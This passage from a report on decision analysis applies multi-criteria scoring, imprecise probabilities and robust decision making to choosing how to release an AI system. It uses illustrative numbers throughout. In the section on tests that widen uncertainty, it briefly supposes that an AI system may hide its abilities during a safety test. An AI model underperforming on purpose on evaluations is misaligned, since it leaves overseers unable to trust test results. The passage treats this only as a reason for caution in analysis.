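A second director who gives benefit 29 points and privacy 14 ends up with roughly the other set of weights. The British government's guide for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because it hardly helps them choose. The guide also has an invented example with four options and four criteria. When one weight rises from 50 to 60 per cent and two others fall by 5 percentage points each, the leading option's score drops from 85 to 82.5, and a rival's rises from 78.5 to 83.

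British rules on public spending allow these scores only for narrowing a long list of options. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. They may not use scoring and weighting without the swing step at any stage.

Because swing weighting takes time, some researchers have looked for shortcuts. One is to ask people only to rank the criteria and let a formula supply *surrogate weights*. A common formula averages all the sets of weights consistent with the ranking. For misuse safety first, benefit second and privacy third, it gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and A beats B by 0.818 to 0.804. Both directors gave that ranking, but the second prefers B, so here the shortcut loses information that affects the choice. *Surrogate Weight Research*, a review of such methods, found that none is best in every setting.

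When groups disagree, averaging their weights can hide the disagreement. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney noted that people usually weigh the pros and cons for each interested party informally, and argued that analysts should do it explicitly. For a release, this could mean one set of weights for security staff and another for hospitals that use the system. Sometimes every group's weights produce the same ranking, and a later section covers methods for finding such rankings.

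### When adding is justified

An additive score suits only people whose preferences meet certain conditions. Panchal gives these conditions in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a lecture for engineers at Purdue University based on Keeney and Raiffa's book.

*Preferential independence* is about outcomes that are certain. Two criteria are preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the levels of the others. Under this condition, a company that would give up 0.3 of benefit for 0.1 of misuse safety when privacy is 0.4 must be willing to make the same exchange when privacy is 0.9.

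*Utility independence* is the same requirement for gambles. Panchal illustrates it with Keeney and Raiffa's example of a fire department valuing its response times. An analyst asks which certain arrival time for the first ladder truck would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes, if the second truck takes 6 minutes. The analyst then asks again with the second truck taking 8 minutes. If the answer changes, the first truck's arrival time is not utility independent of the second's.

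These questions also test the scores themselves. In the example, the misuse score falls by the same amount for each dollar lost, which suits a company that finds a certain loss of $40 million as bad as an even chance of losing nothing or $80 million. A company that dislikes gambles might accept a certain loss of up to $50 million to avoid that gamble. Its score for a $50 million loss would then be 0.5 rather than 0.375. If the company dislikes gambles over the whole scale, B's score when misuse proves easy would be at least 0.68 rather than 0.6.

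In *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), Keeney showed that a decision with *n* criteria needs only *n* assumptions to restrict the utility function to an additive or a multiplicative form. Each assumption involves either exchanges between two criteria or gambles on one, so people can judge whether it fits them. He applied the result to a decision with six criteria about developing Mexico City's airport facilities. For the AI release, the three assumptions would be that:

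- preferences among gambles on misuse safety do not depend on privacy or benefit
- exchanges between misuse safety and privacy do not depend on benefit
- exchanges between misuse safety and benefit do not depend on privacy.

The second condition could easily fail. If benefit is low because few people use the system, weak privacy affects few people, and the company may accept a larger loss of privacy for the same gain in misuse safety. Scoring privacy by the number of people whose conversations are exposed might solve the problem. Panchal recommends looking for new criteria like this one when the original ones are not independent.

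### Harms that strike together

If the assumptions hold, the utility function has this form, where Π means that the brackets for all the criteria are multiplied together:

*1 + Ku = Π(1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ)*

The weight *kᵢ* is now the utility of an outcome that is best on criterion *i* and worst on all the others. The weights need not add up to 1. An outcome that is best on everything must have a utility of 1, so *K* has to satisfy 1 + *K* = Π(1 + *K·kᵢ*). For two criteria this gives *K* = (1 − *k₁* − *k₂*)/(*k₁k₂*), and the formula becomes:

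*u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂*

If the weights add up to 1, the last term disappears and the score is additive. The last term lets the score reflect whether harms coincide. Suppose two harms each have a 10 per cent chance, and each criterion scores 1 if its harm doesn't happen and 0 if it does. The additive score below uses weights of 0.5, and the multiplicative one uses *k₁* = *k₂* = 0.6, which makes *K* about −0.56.

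| The two harms | Chance of neither | Chance of exactly one | Chance of both | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike together | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Are independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| Never strike together | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The additive score is 0.90 in every row because it uses only the separate probability of each harm. In the multiplicative score, the first harm lowers utility by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, and the second lowers it by 0.6, from 0.6 to 0. A company with these preferences therefore prefers that the harms never coincide, even though it then suffers some harm 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. Keeney and Raiffa's test for an additive score is to offer people two gambles. In the first, both criteria turn out well or both turn out badly, with equal probability. In the second, exactly one criterion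 turns out badly, and each is equally likely to be that one. Only people who are indifferent between the gambles, whatever the levels of the two criteria, should add their scores.

The opposite preference can also be reasonable. With *k₁* = *k₂* = 0.4, *K* is 1.25, and the first harm lowers the score by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The score is then 0.88 if the harms never coincide and 0.90 if they always do. This preference would suit a company that would have to withdraw its system after either harm and so has less to lose from the second. The sign of *K*, like the weights, depends on a value judgment.

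The fire department example shows how large the effect can be. Ladder trucks and fire engines can partly substitute for each other. In Panchal's figures, utility falls by 0.24 if only the ladder trucks are as late as the scale allows, and by 0.16 if only the engines are. If both are that late, utility falls by 1.0, although the separate losses add up to only 0.40.

AI safeguards may resemble fire trucks in this respect, since monitoring can catch some of the misuse that gets past filters. The same score applies to the thefts of stored conversations in the last section, where misuse has a 20 per cent chance of proving easy and thieves have a 10 per cent chance of breaking in. If the two are independent, the multiplicative score with weights of 0.6 is 0.876. If thefts happen only when misuse is easy, it drops to 0.860. An additive score with equal weights is 0.85 in both cases. A company that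 uses an additive score therefore does not need to estimate how the harms are linked, but only because it has assumed that the link does not matter to it.

### AHP, TOPSIS and outranking

Several other methods use weights but combine the scores differently. The next table applies some of them to the example, with *p* = 0.2 and weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Each row has its own scale, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

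| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.806 |
| AHP | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.326 |
| AHP, with A listed twice | 0.2494 | 0.2526 | 0.2487 |
| TOPSIS | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PROMETHEE, any lead counts in full | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty, people compare criteria in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. They compare the options on each criterion in the same way. If misuse safety is 7 times as important as privacy and 3.5 times as important as benefit, benefit should be twice as important as privacy. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so AHP calculates the weights that fit them best and measures how inconsistent they are. The usual questions about importance don't mention the range of each criterion, so people using AHP can make the mistake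 that swing weighting avoids.

AHP then converts the options' scores on each criterion into shares that add up to 1. The table assumes that people's comparisons match the ratios of the scores exactly. A narrowly beats B, but if somebody lists A a second time under another name, B beats A. Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. It happens because A has high scores for privacy and benefit, so a second A takes a large share of both. Differences in privacy and benefit then count for less relative to differences in misuse safety, although the weights are the same.

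Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example of this fault in 1983. Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because a thing may be worth less when there are more copies of it. That is true of some goods, but listing a release twice does not make it more common. If rarity matters, the company can add it as a criterion. Saaty later offered a version that divides each score by the best score on the list instead of the total. This version puts B first in the example, with or without the copy of A. A new option that beats the best score can still cause a reversal.

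*TOPSIS*, which Hwang and Yoon published in 1981, compares each option with two imaginary ones, one with the best score on the list for every criterion and one with the worst. It rescales and weights the scores, measures each option's distance from both imaginary options, and divides the distance from the worst by the sum of the two distances. An option that matches the best one gets 1. The imaginary options depend on the list, so adding a very bad option can change the order of the others. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) uses a "fuzzy" version, in which experts weight criteria in words and the analysts turn each word into a low, a middle and a high number. This is easier for the experts, but it leaves the analysts to choose the numbers for each word.

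*Outranking* methods compare actual options in pairs. They suit cases where a very good score on one criterion should not make up for a very bad one on another. In ELECTRE, option X outranks Y if the criteria on which X is at least as good have enough combined weight, and Y is not ahead by more than a fixed veto gap on any criterion. Suppose the company requires a combined weight of 0.6 and sets the veto gap at 0.6. C outranks B with a weight of 0.8, and B outranks A with a weight of 0.7. C does not outrank A, because A is ahead by 0.7 on benefit, which exceeds the veto gap. ELECTRE leaves A and C unranked against each other, which may be accurate but doesn't help the company if it must choose between them.

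PROMETHEE converts each difference between two options into a strength of preference from 0 to 1 and weights it. Each option's final score is the average strength with which it beats the others, minus the average strength with which they beat it. If any lead counts in full, C comes first because it leads on misuse safety, though by only 0.10 over B. If leads count in proportion to their size, B comes first and the order is the same as under the additive score. The Government Analysis Function points out that outranking methods produce only an order, so they can't be used to compare the size of an option's benefits with its cost.

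With the same weights, each of the three options has now come first under at least one method. A company could choose the method that favours the release it already wanted, so it should commit to a method before it sees the scores. *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (2026) ranks the methods by visibility and adoption but warns that this does not measure their quality, so popularity is a poor guide to choosing one. Multi-attribute utility theory has the advantage that its assumptions are about preferences, which people can check against their own.

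### Applications to AI

The study closest to a deployment decision is about self-driving cars. *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljevic, List and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 19 experts from fields such as engineering, philosophy and public policy judged 13 possible harms and 8 possible benefits. The experts compared four schemes: no self-driving cars, self-driving cars without regulation, regulated cars that anyone may own, and regulated cars that only commercial fleets may own. They rated the severity of each harm under all four schemes and the size of each benefit under the three with self-driving cars, first on a 4-point scale and then, after seeing the results, on a 10-point scale. They also rated the importance of each of the 21 criteria, and the team rescaled each expert's importance ratings to add up to 100.

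Regulated fleets came out best, with the least harm and the most benefit. Regulated private ownership was slightly behind. The experts expected the most harm from having no self-driving cars, and somewhat less from unregulated ones. Unregulated cars matched or beat the regulated schemes only on the benefit that included economic growth. All but a couple of the experts had similar views on the importance of the criteria.

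The choice of criteria helped produce this result. Two of the eight benefits were "ensuring oversight and accountability" and "recognizing appropriate governmental and policy roles", which a regulated scheme provides almost by definition. The experts rated oversight among the top two benefits. Some effects also counted twice. Traffic jams appeared among the harms as lost time and among the benefits as jams avoided.

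The weights measured importance, and Dubljevic and colleagues describe no swing step, so the weights may not match the ranges of the ratings. The same people supplied the facts and the values, and most of them also wrote the study. Under the British guide, subject experts assess how the options perform, while the people responsible for the decision supply the preferences. It would be useful to repeat the study with drivers and pedestrians setting the weights, and without the two criteria that reward regulation itself.

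Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) address what they call the "n > 2 criteria problem", the difficulty of making decisions about AI when more than two criteria matter. They simulate scenarios in which a medical institution chooses among ten diagnostic AI tools that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They rank the tools under four sets of weights, using a weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and VIKOR, a method that considers both an option's total shortfall from the best scores and its largest single shortfall, and then vary the weights to see how the rankings change. This design can show how much a choice depends on the method and the weights, but not which method leads to better care, because no patients are involved.

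Other work uses these methods for narrower choices about AI. Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026), in *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration*, apply AHP to public bodies' decisions about adopting AI. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing among published AI models, is meant to address a limitation of earlier studies, which mostly compare a few fixed options on criteria that experts chose in advance. A company planning a release has a related problem because it can combine filters, monitoring and access rules in many ways, and the options it compares may not include the best combination.

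A weighted sum can also give the highest total to an option with an unacceptable score on one criterion. Under the second set of weights, A wins although its misuse safety is 0 if misuse proves easy. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) tries to prevent this by setting minimum levels for values such as dignity, justice and privacy. Decision-makers exclude or reconsider any option below a minimum before applying any weights. If the company required misuse safety of at least 0.5 in both states, it would drop A, and B would beat C by 0.76 to 0.70 under the second set of weights. If it also required privacy of at least 0.5, only C would be left, whatever the weights.

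## When the evidence does not fix one probability

The combined scores in the last section assumed that *p*, the probability that misuse proves easy, is 0.2. Suppose instead that the company's evidence shows only that *p* is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.30. With weights of 0.7 for misuse safety, 0.1 for privacy and 0.2 for benefit, the expected utilities are:

- open release (A): 0.92 − 0.63*p*
- monitored and filtered release (B): 0.865 − 0.245*p*
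- release to vetted users (C): 0.82 − 0.07*p*

A is best if *p* is below about 0.143, C is best if *p* is above about 0.257, and B is best in between. The company has settled its weights but still can't tell which release to choose.

### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out, and called the result a *credal set*. He thought a clear-headed person could consider the evidence and still find any exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Peter Walley developed much of the mathematics in a 1991 book.

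The example has only two states, so its credal set is every *p* from 0.05 to 0.30. With more states, analysts can express what they know as lower and upper bounds on the expected values of chosen quantities, such as "expected damage is between $5 million and $40 million a year." The credal set then contains every distribution that satisfies all the bounds. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) defines credal sets this way.

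Each distribution in the set gives an option an expected utility. The smallest of these is the option's *lower expectation* and the largest is its *upper expectation*.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper expectation (*p* = 0.05) | 0.8885 | 0.8528 | 0.8165 |
| Lower expectation (*p* = 0.30) | 0.7310 | 0.7915 | 0.7990 |

Walley interpreted lower expectations as prices. Someone with this credal set would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if misuse proves easy, and would sell the ticket for 30 cents or more. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell, whereas someone who was sure that *p* is 0.2 would buy below 20 cents and sell above it.

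The two expectations omit some of the information in the credal set. If the evidence narrowed *p* to between 0.05 and 0.12, A's expected utility would range from 0.844 to 0.889 and B's from 0.836 to 0.853. The ranges overlap, yet A is better for every *p* in the set. Anyone comparing two options therefore has to use the same *p* for both.

### Missing data and disagreeing experts

Touzet and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty about AI risk to a short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and a training process whose results even the developers struggle to interpret. Thinking harder doesn't supply the missing data, and Weirich says in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that a probability may stay imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives.

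A single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that people know is fair with one they know nothing about. Someone who had to use a single number would probably give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The credal set for the fair coin contains only 0.5, while the set for the other coin contains everything from 0 to 1. But the width of the set doesn't reliably measure the amount of evidence, because two good witnesses who contradict each other also produce a wide set.

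Missing data about how two harms are linked has the same effect. In the earlier example, there was a 20 per cent chance that misuse would prove easy and a 10 per cent chance that thieves would steal stored conversations. Without any information about the link, the chance of both could be from 0 to 10 per cent, and the chance of at least one could be from 20 to 30 per cent. The figure of 2 per cent for both came from assuming that the two were independent.

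Experts who disagree also produce a credal set. Suppose one expert puts *p* at 0.05 and another at 0.30. The first should recommend A and the second C. If the company averages their answers, it gets 0.175, and B comes out best with 0.822, against 0.810 for A and 0.808 for C. B may be a reasonable compromise, but neither expert thinks it is the best release. The average would also be 0.175 if both experts had given that figure, so a director who sees only the average can't tell whether they disagreed.

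Averaging experts' probabilities can make harms dependent in the result when every expert considers them independent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The experts therefore put the chance that both events happen at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively, which averages to 5/18. The average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. Levi nevertheless wanted a credal set to include every weighted average of its members, because he saw each average as a possible way to settle the disagreement. A company concerned about harms occurring together may prefer to keep only the experts' original distributions.

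### Four decision rules

Once there is a set of distributions, "choose the highest expected utility" no longer picks out one option. Several rules could replace it, and two of the best known are E-admissibility and maximality. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that both reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member. They can differ when the set has more than one.

*E-admissibility*, which Levi defended, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. All three releases pass, since each is best for some *p* between 0.05 and 0.30.

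*Maximality*, Walley's rule, rejects an option only if one particular rival has higher expected utility under every distribution. All three releases pass this test too. Maximality and E-admissibility would disagree if the company could also use A in half its markets and B in the other half, and running two systems lowered the combined score by 0.005. This mixed release beats A if *p* is 0.30, and it beats both B and C if *p* is 0.05, so no single rival is always better and maximality permits it. But its expected utility is always 0.005 below the average of A's and B's, so for every value of *p*, at least one of them is better. E-admissibility therefore rejects it.

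*Maximin expected utility* chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. This is C, with 0.799 against 0.7915 for B and 0.731 for A. All three releases do worst when *p* is 0.30, the top of the range, so the rule gives the same result as assuming *p* is 0.30, and the bottom of the range makes no difference. If the company lowered the top to 0.25, maximin would choose B.

When options do badly in different states, maximin can choose one that is never best. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. A second bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and is worth more on average if the probability of heads is below about 41 per cent. A third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and is worth more on average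 if the probability of heads is above 35 per cent. At every possible probability, therefore, at least one of the other two bets is better than the certain 2.35.

Many people seem to avoid unknown probabilities, as maximin requires. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Maximin fits both, because the chances of winning the preferred bets are exactly 1/3 and 2/3, while the chances of winning the other bets could be as low as 0 and 1/3.

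Under *minimax regret*, an option's regret at each *p* is the difference between it and the best option for that *p*. The rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. B's greatest regret is 0.036, at *p* = 0.05, where A is better. A's is 0.068, at *p* = 0.30, and C's is 0.072, at *p* = 0.05. B is therefore the choice, and would still be if the top of the range were 0.60 instead of 0.30.

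A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives an example with four stocks and three economic scenarios, in which each stock's maximum regret is taken over the scenarios rather than over probabilities. Two of the stocks have maximum regrets of 26 and 27, so the investor picks the first. Adding a stock that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the others raises the first stock's maximum regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27. The investor now picks the second stock, although the new one has a maximum regret of 49 and would not be chosen.

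If the company can rule out part of its credal set, the list of options that E-admissibility and maximality permit gets shorter or stays the same, as Troffaes points out. Maximin and minimax regret usually select one option even when the company knows very little. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, both would select C. This helps a company that must decide by Friday, but a definite answer doesn't mean the evidence is strong. If E-admissibility leaves several releases, the company has to choose among them on other grounds, such as how easily it could reverse each one.

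### Why not choose one probability anyway?

A *Bayesian*, in the strict sense used here, holds that a rational person's beliefs always fit a single probability distribution. On this view, the company should use its best estimate of *p* and maximise expected utility. If it can't decide among values from 0.05 to 0.30, it could treat them as equally likely. The mean is then 0.175, and B is best.

But "equally likely" depends on how people describe the unknown quantity. The company could equally well say that misuse has a 1 in *n* chance of proving easy, with *n* between 3.3 and 20. Treating all values of *n* as equally likely gives a mean probability of about 0.108, which makes A the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument about ice in a cloud, which can be described by how long it stays there or how fast it falls. A Bayesian can reply that the company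 should consider which description suits its evidence, but often it won't have a good reason to prefer one.

Credal sets also have a regress problem. Someone who doubts that *p* is exactly 0.2 should also doubt that its range ends at exactly 0.30. Defenders answer that a model needs only as much detail as the decision requires. This is a fair answer if the company checks whether moving the ends of the range changes its choice. Here, under maximin, moving them changes the choice from C to B.

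A range can also be too wide to learn from. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, it could still be anything from 0 to 1 after any ordinary test result, because such a result does not change a starting probability of 0 or 1. The narrower range, 0.05 to 0.30, does change. If a test that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates that misuse is hard, the range becomes about 0.01 to 0.10, and A is best at every value in it.

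### Losing money over several choices

Incomplete rankings can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose the company plans an open release, then switches to B, and then switches back to an open release that has lost 0.05 of its benefit through the delay. E-admissibility and maximality permit each switch if the company compares only the two releases involved, but the company ends up with a release that is worse than its original plan for every *p*.

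Adam Elga made a similar objection in 2010 with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone could have an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing it seems permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga argued that no rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both, and concluded that rational people should have exact probabilities.

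Jacob Chandler and others replied that one such rule does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted the point in an erratum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both and argue that the stricter rule gives odd results in other cases. A practical remedy is to compare whole plans instead of single steps. Taking both bets is better in every state than refusing both, and keeping the open release is better than switching away and back. This works only if the company knows in advance which choices are coming, or at least remembers the ones it has made.

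### When a test makes things less certain

New information can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*. Roger White published an example in 2010. Someone takes a statement that an observer knows nothing about and writes either the statement or its denial, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. That person paints over the coin so that the observer can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. The statement lands face up, so the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true. The observer's probability for heads was exactly 0.5 before the toss and is now a range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. White thought this absurd, because seeing a statement the observer knows nothing about should not change the observer's view of a fair coin.

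The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose the company is sure that *p* is 0.2, and someone offers it a free test of whether misuse is easy. The test is equally likely to be right whether or not misuse is easy, but the company knows only that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, since a system may hide its abilities.

| | Range of *p* | Maximin chooses | Minimax regret chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
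| Before the test | 0.20 | B | B |
| Test reports that misuse is easy | 0.14 to 0.50 | C | C |
| Test reports that misuse is hard | 0.06 to 0.27 | C | B |

A company that uses maximin can foresee that it will choose C whatever the test result. By its present estimate of *p*, C is worth 0.806 and B is worth 0.816, so it would give up as much as 0.010 of its score to avoid seeing a free test. Bayesians regard this as a serious defect, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility with a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information.

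Part of the reply is that the wider range is correct. People who agreed about *p* but disagreed about the test's reliability would disagree about *p* after seeing the result, and none of them would have made a mistake. Paying to avoid the test is harder to defend, but whether the company would do so depends on its decision rule. E-admissibility permits B after either result, so the company could keep B and lose nothing. Under minimax regret, the test affects the choice as one would hope. A company that uses maximin could decide beforehand to keep B whatever the result, which would make the test harmless but also useless. Both Troffaes and Denœux note that Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, argued for E-admissibility over maximin when decisions come in sequence. The case against maximin seems stronger than the case against credal sets.

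### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

*Deep uncertainty* is uncertainty so great that analysts cannot agree on, or justify, a particular probability distribution. *Robust decision making* is a procedure for such cases. Instead of asking which future is likely, analysts ask in which futures a plan would do badly:

1. Choose a plan and define what counts as failure.
2. List the main unknowns and calculate how the plan does under many combinations of them.
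3. Look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Real studies may use thousands of combinations, but 24 are enough to show the idea. Suppose the company tests B and counts it as a failure if it is more than 0.04 behind the better of A and C. The two unknowns are *p* and how well the filters and monitoring work if misuse proves easy, for which the example assumed a misuse safety score of 0.6. The table shows how far B falls behind, with 0 where it leads.

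| B's misuse safety if misuse proves easy | *p* = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 0.4 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B fails in seven of the 24 combinations, and in all seven the safeguards work worse than expected. B never fails when their score is at least 0.6, whatever *p* is. The company would therefore learn more from testing its safeguards than from arguing about *p*. It could also plan to switch to C if tests put the score at 0.4 or lower. If switching itself causes no loss, this plan fails in four combinations, all with *p* at 0.05 or 0.10. In those cases the company is too cautious, and at *p* = 0.05 it does worse than if it had kept B, since C is 0.072 behind A.

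Nobody has said how likely each combination is, so seven failures out of 24 cannot be read as a 29 per cent chance of failure. The analysts also choose the unknowns, their ranges and the definition of failure, so the procedure can leave out a danger nobody thought of. Its advantage is that people who disagree about *p* can still agree on where a plan is weak.

Economists have used some of these ideas in climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, reports that the most common response to deep uncertainty is still to change one assumption at a time and see whether the results hold. It finds that maximin is often too conservative. It also describes a 2012 study that applied minimax regret to DICE, a widely used model. The study treated the climate's sensitivity, the damage from warming, and the weights on growth and the environment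 as uncertain.

### Applications to AI policy

Little published work applies these methods to AI, and the closest examples propose an approach without calculating anything. The online post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* recommends designing policies that perform well across thousands of generated scenarios and can be adapted later. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early and respond quickly to change. Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* argues more generally that analysts should use several models and work out robust solutions with the public, because both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

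Mengesha (2026) makes the most specific proposal, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI companies' safety policies mostly describe how to prevent harm, and Mengesha argues that they give too little guidance on what everyone should do if prevention fails. Companies and regulators may never agree on the probability of a disaster, but they can tell each other how they would respond to signs of one. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety controls in biology laboratories. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

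Mengesha expects companies to resist, because fixed triggers limit their freedom and badly chosen ones cause false alarms or miss real harm. The proposal includes incentives such as a bond that a company loses if it doesn't act when its own trigger is met. The proposal describes robust decision making but doesn't model any scenario, so it can't show which plans would fail. A developer could start much smaller by publishing a table like the one above for its next release.

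## Comparing options when the weights are not settled

People often agree on which criteria matter most before they agree on numbers. Suppose the directors accept that *p* is 0.2, that misuse safety counts at least as much as benefit, and that benefit counts at least as much as privacy. They agree on nothing else. Every set of weights in that order is a mixture of the first three in this table:

| Weights (misuse safety / privacy / benefit) | A | B | C |
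|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| one third each | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.806 |

The agreed order rules out none of the releases, because each is best for some weights that respect that order. The first three rows are also enough to compare any two releases, because a release that scores at least as high as another in all three also does so for every mixture of them. No release scores at least as high as another in all three rows.

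### Keeping every set of weights that fits

The directors could narrow the range by answering questions about particular choices. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) starts from such answers because people find it hard to state a value function directly. The analyst keeps every value function that fits the answers. One option is *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and *possibly preferred* if it is at least as good under one or more.

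With only the order of importance, every release is possibly preferred to every other, and none is necessarily preferred. Suppose a director compares two imaginary releases with equal privacy. One has misuse safety of 0.9 and benefit of 0.35, and the other has 0.8 on both. If she prefers the safer one, she gives misuse safety at least 4.5 times the weight of benefit. B and C then both score higher than A under all the remaining weights, but they are still unranked against each other. If she would prefer the safer release even with a benefit of 0.30, the ratio of misuse safety's weight to benefit's is at least 5, and C scores at least as high as B under all the weights that remain.

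Corrente and colleagues also allow scores to be ranges. The company might know only that B's privacy score lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A necessary preference must then hold for every score in the range as well as for every value function.

### Counting the weights that favour each option

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) measures how much of the range of weights favours each option. Its main result is the *rank acceptability index*, which *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) defines as the probability that an option takes a given rank. If all weights in the directors' order are equally likely, the figures are:

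| Release | First | Second | Last | Average of the weights that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 15% | 27% | 0.51 / 0.15 / 0.33 |
| B | 23% | 76% | 1% | 0.69 / 0.05 / 0.27 |
| C | 19% | 10% | 71% | 0.82 / 0.06 / 0.12 |

The last column is the *central weight vector*, the weights that would typically lead a director to choose each release. She can check whether the weights for C match her own.

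A comes first most often, but it comes last for more than a quarter of the weights. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) advises looking for options that sometimes take the top ranks and almost never the bottom ones. B fits that advice best, but a company that wanted the option most likely to come first would choose A.

The percentages depend on which weights the analyst treats as equally likely. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to rankings of countries by their progress in AI, notes that analysts can draw weights uniformly when they know nothing about them. If the company dropped the agreed order and drew weights uniformly, A would come first in 85 per cent of draws, B in 4 per cent and C in 11 per cent. The percentages also depend on the scales. If a misuse safety score of 0 stood for $160 million of damage instead of $80 million, and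 the directors stated the same order of importance, A's share would rise from 58 to 84 per cent with no change to the releases. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) covers how to choose the distribution of weights. Until there is a reason to choose a particular distribution, the percentages describe the range of weights and are little guide to which release is right.

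SMAA can also allow for uncertain facts. An option's *confidence factor* is the probability that it comes first if the decision-maker holds that option's central weights. With the weights in B's row, B is best whenever *p* is above about 0.11. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30, B's confidence factor is therefore about 75 per cent.

### Stochastic dominance

All these comparisons assume that equal differences in a score matter equally. The directors may not have settled whether they do either, since a company might find the second $40 million of damage much worse than the first. *Stochastic dominance* compares uncertain options without fixing the utility of each result. The table shows the percentage of dangerous requests that three invented filters block in three equally likely states.

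| Filter | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Results from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Y | 85 | 60 | 75 | 60, 75, 85 |
| Z | 65 | 95 | 65 | 65, 65, 95 |

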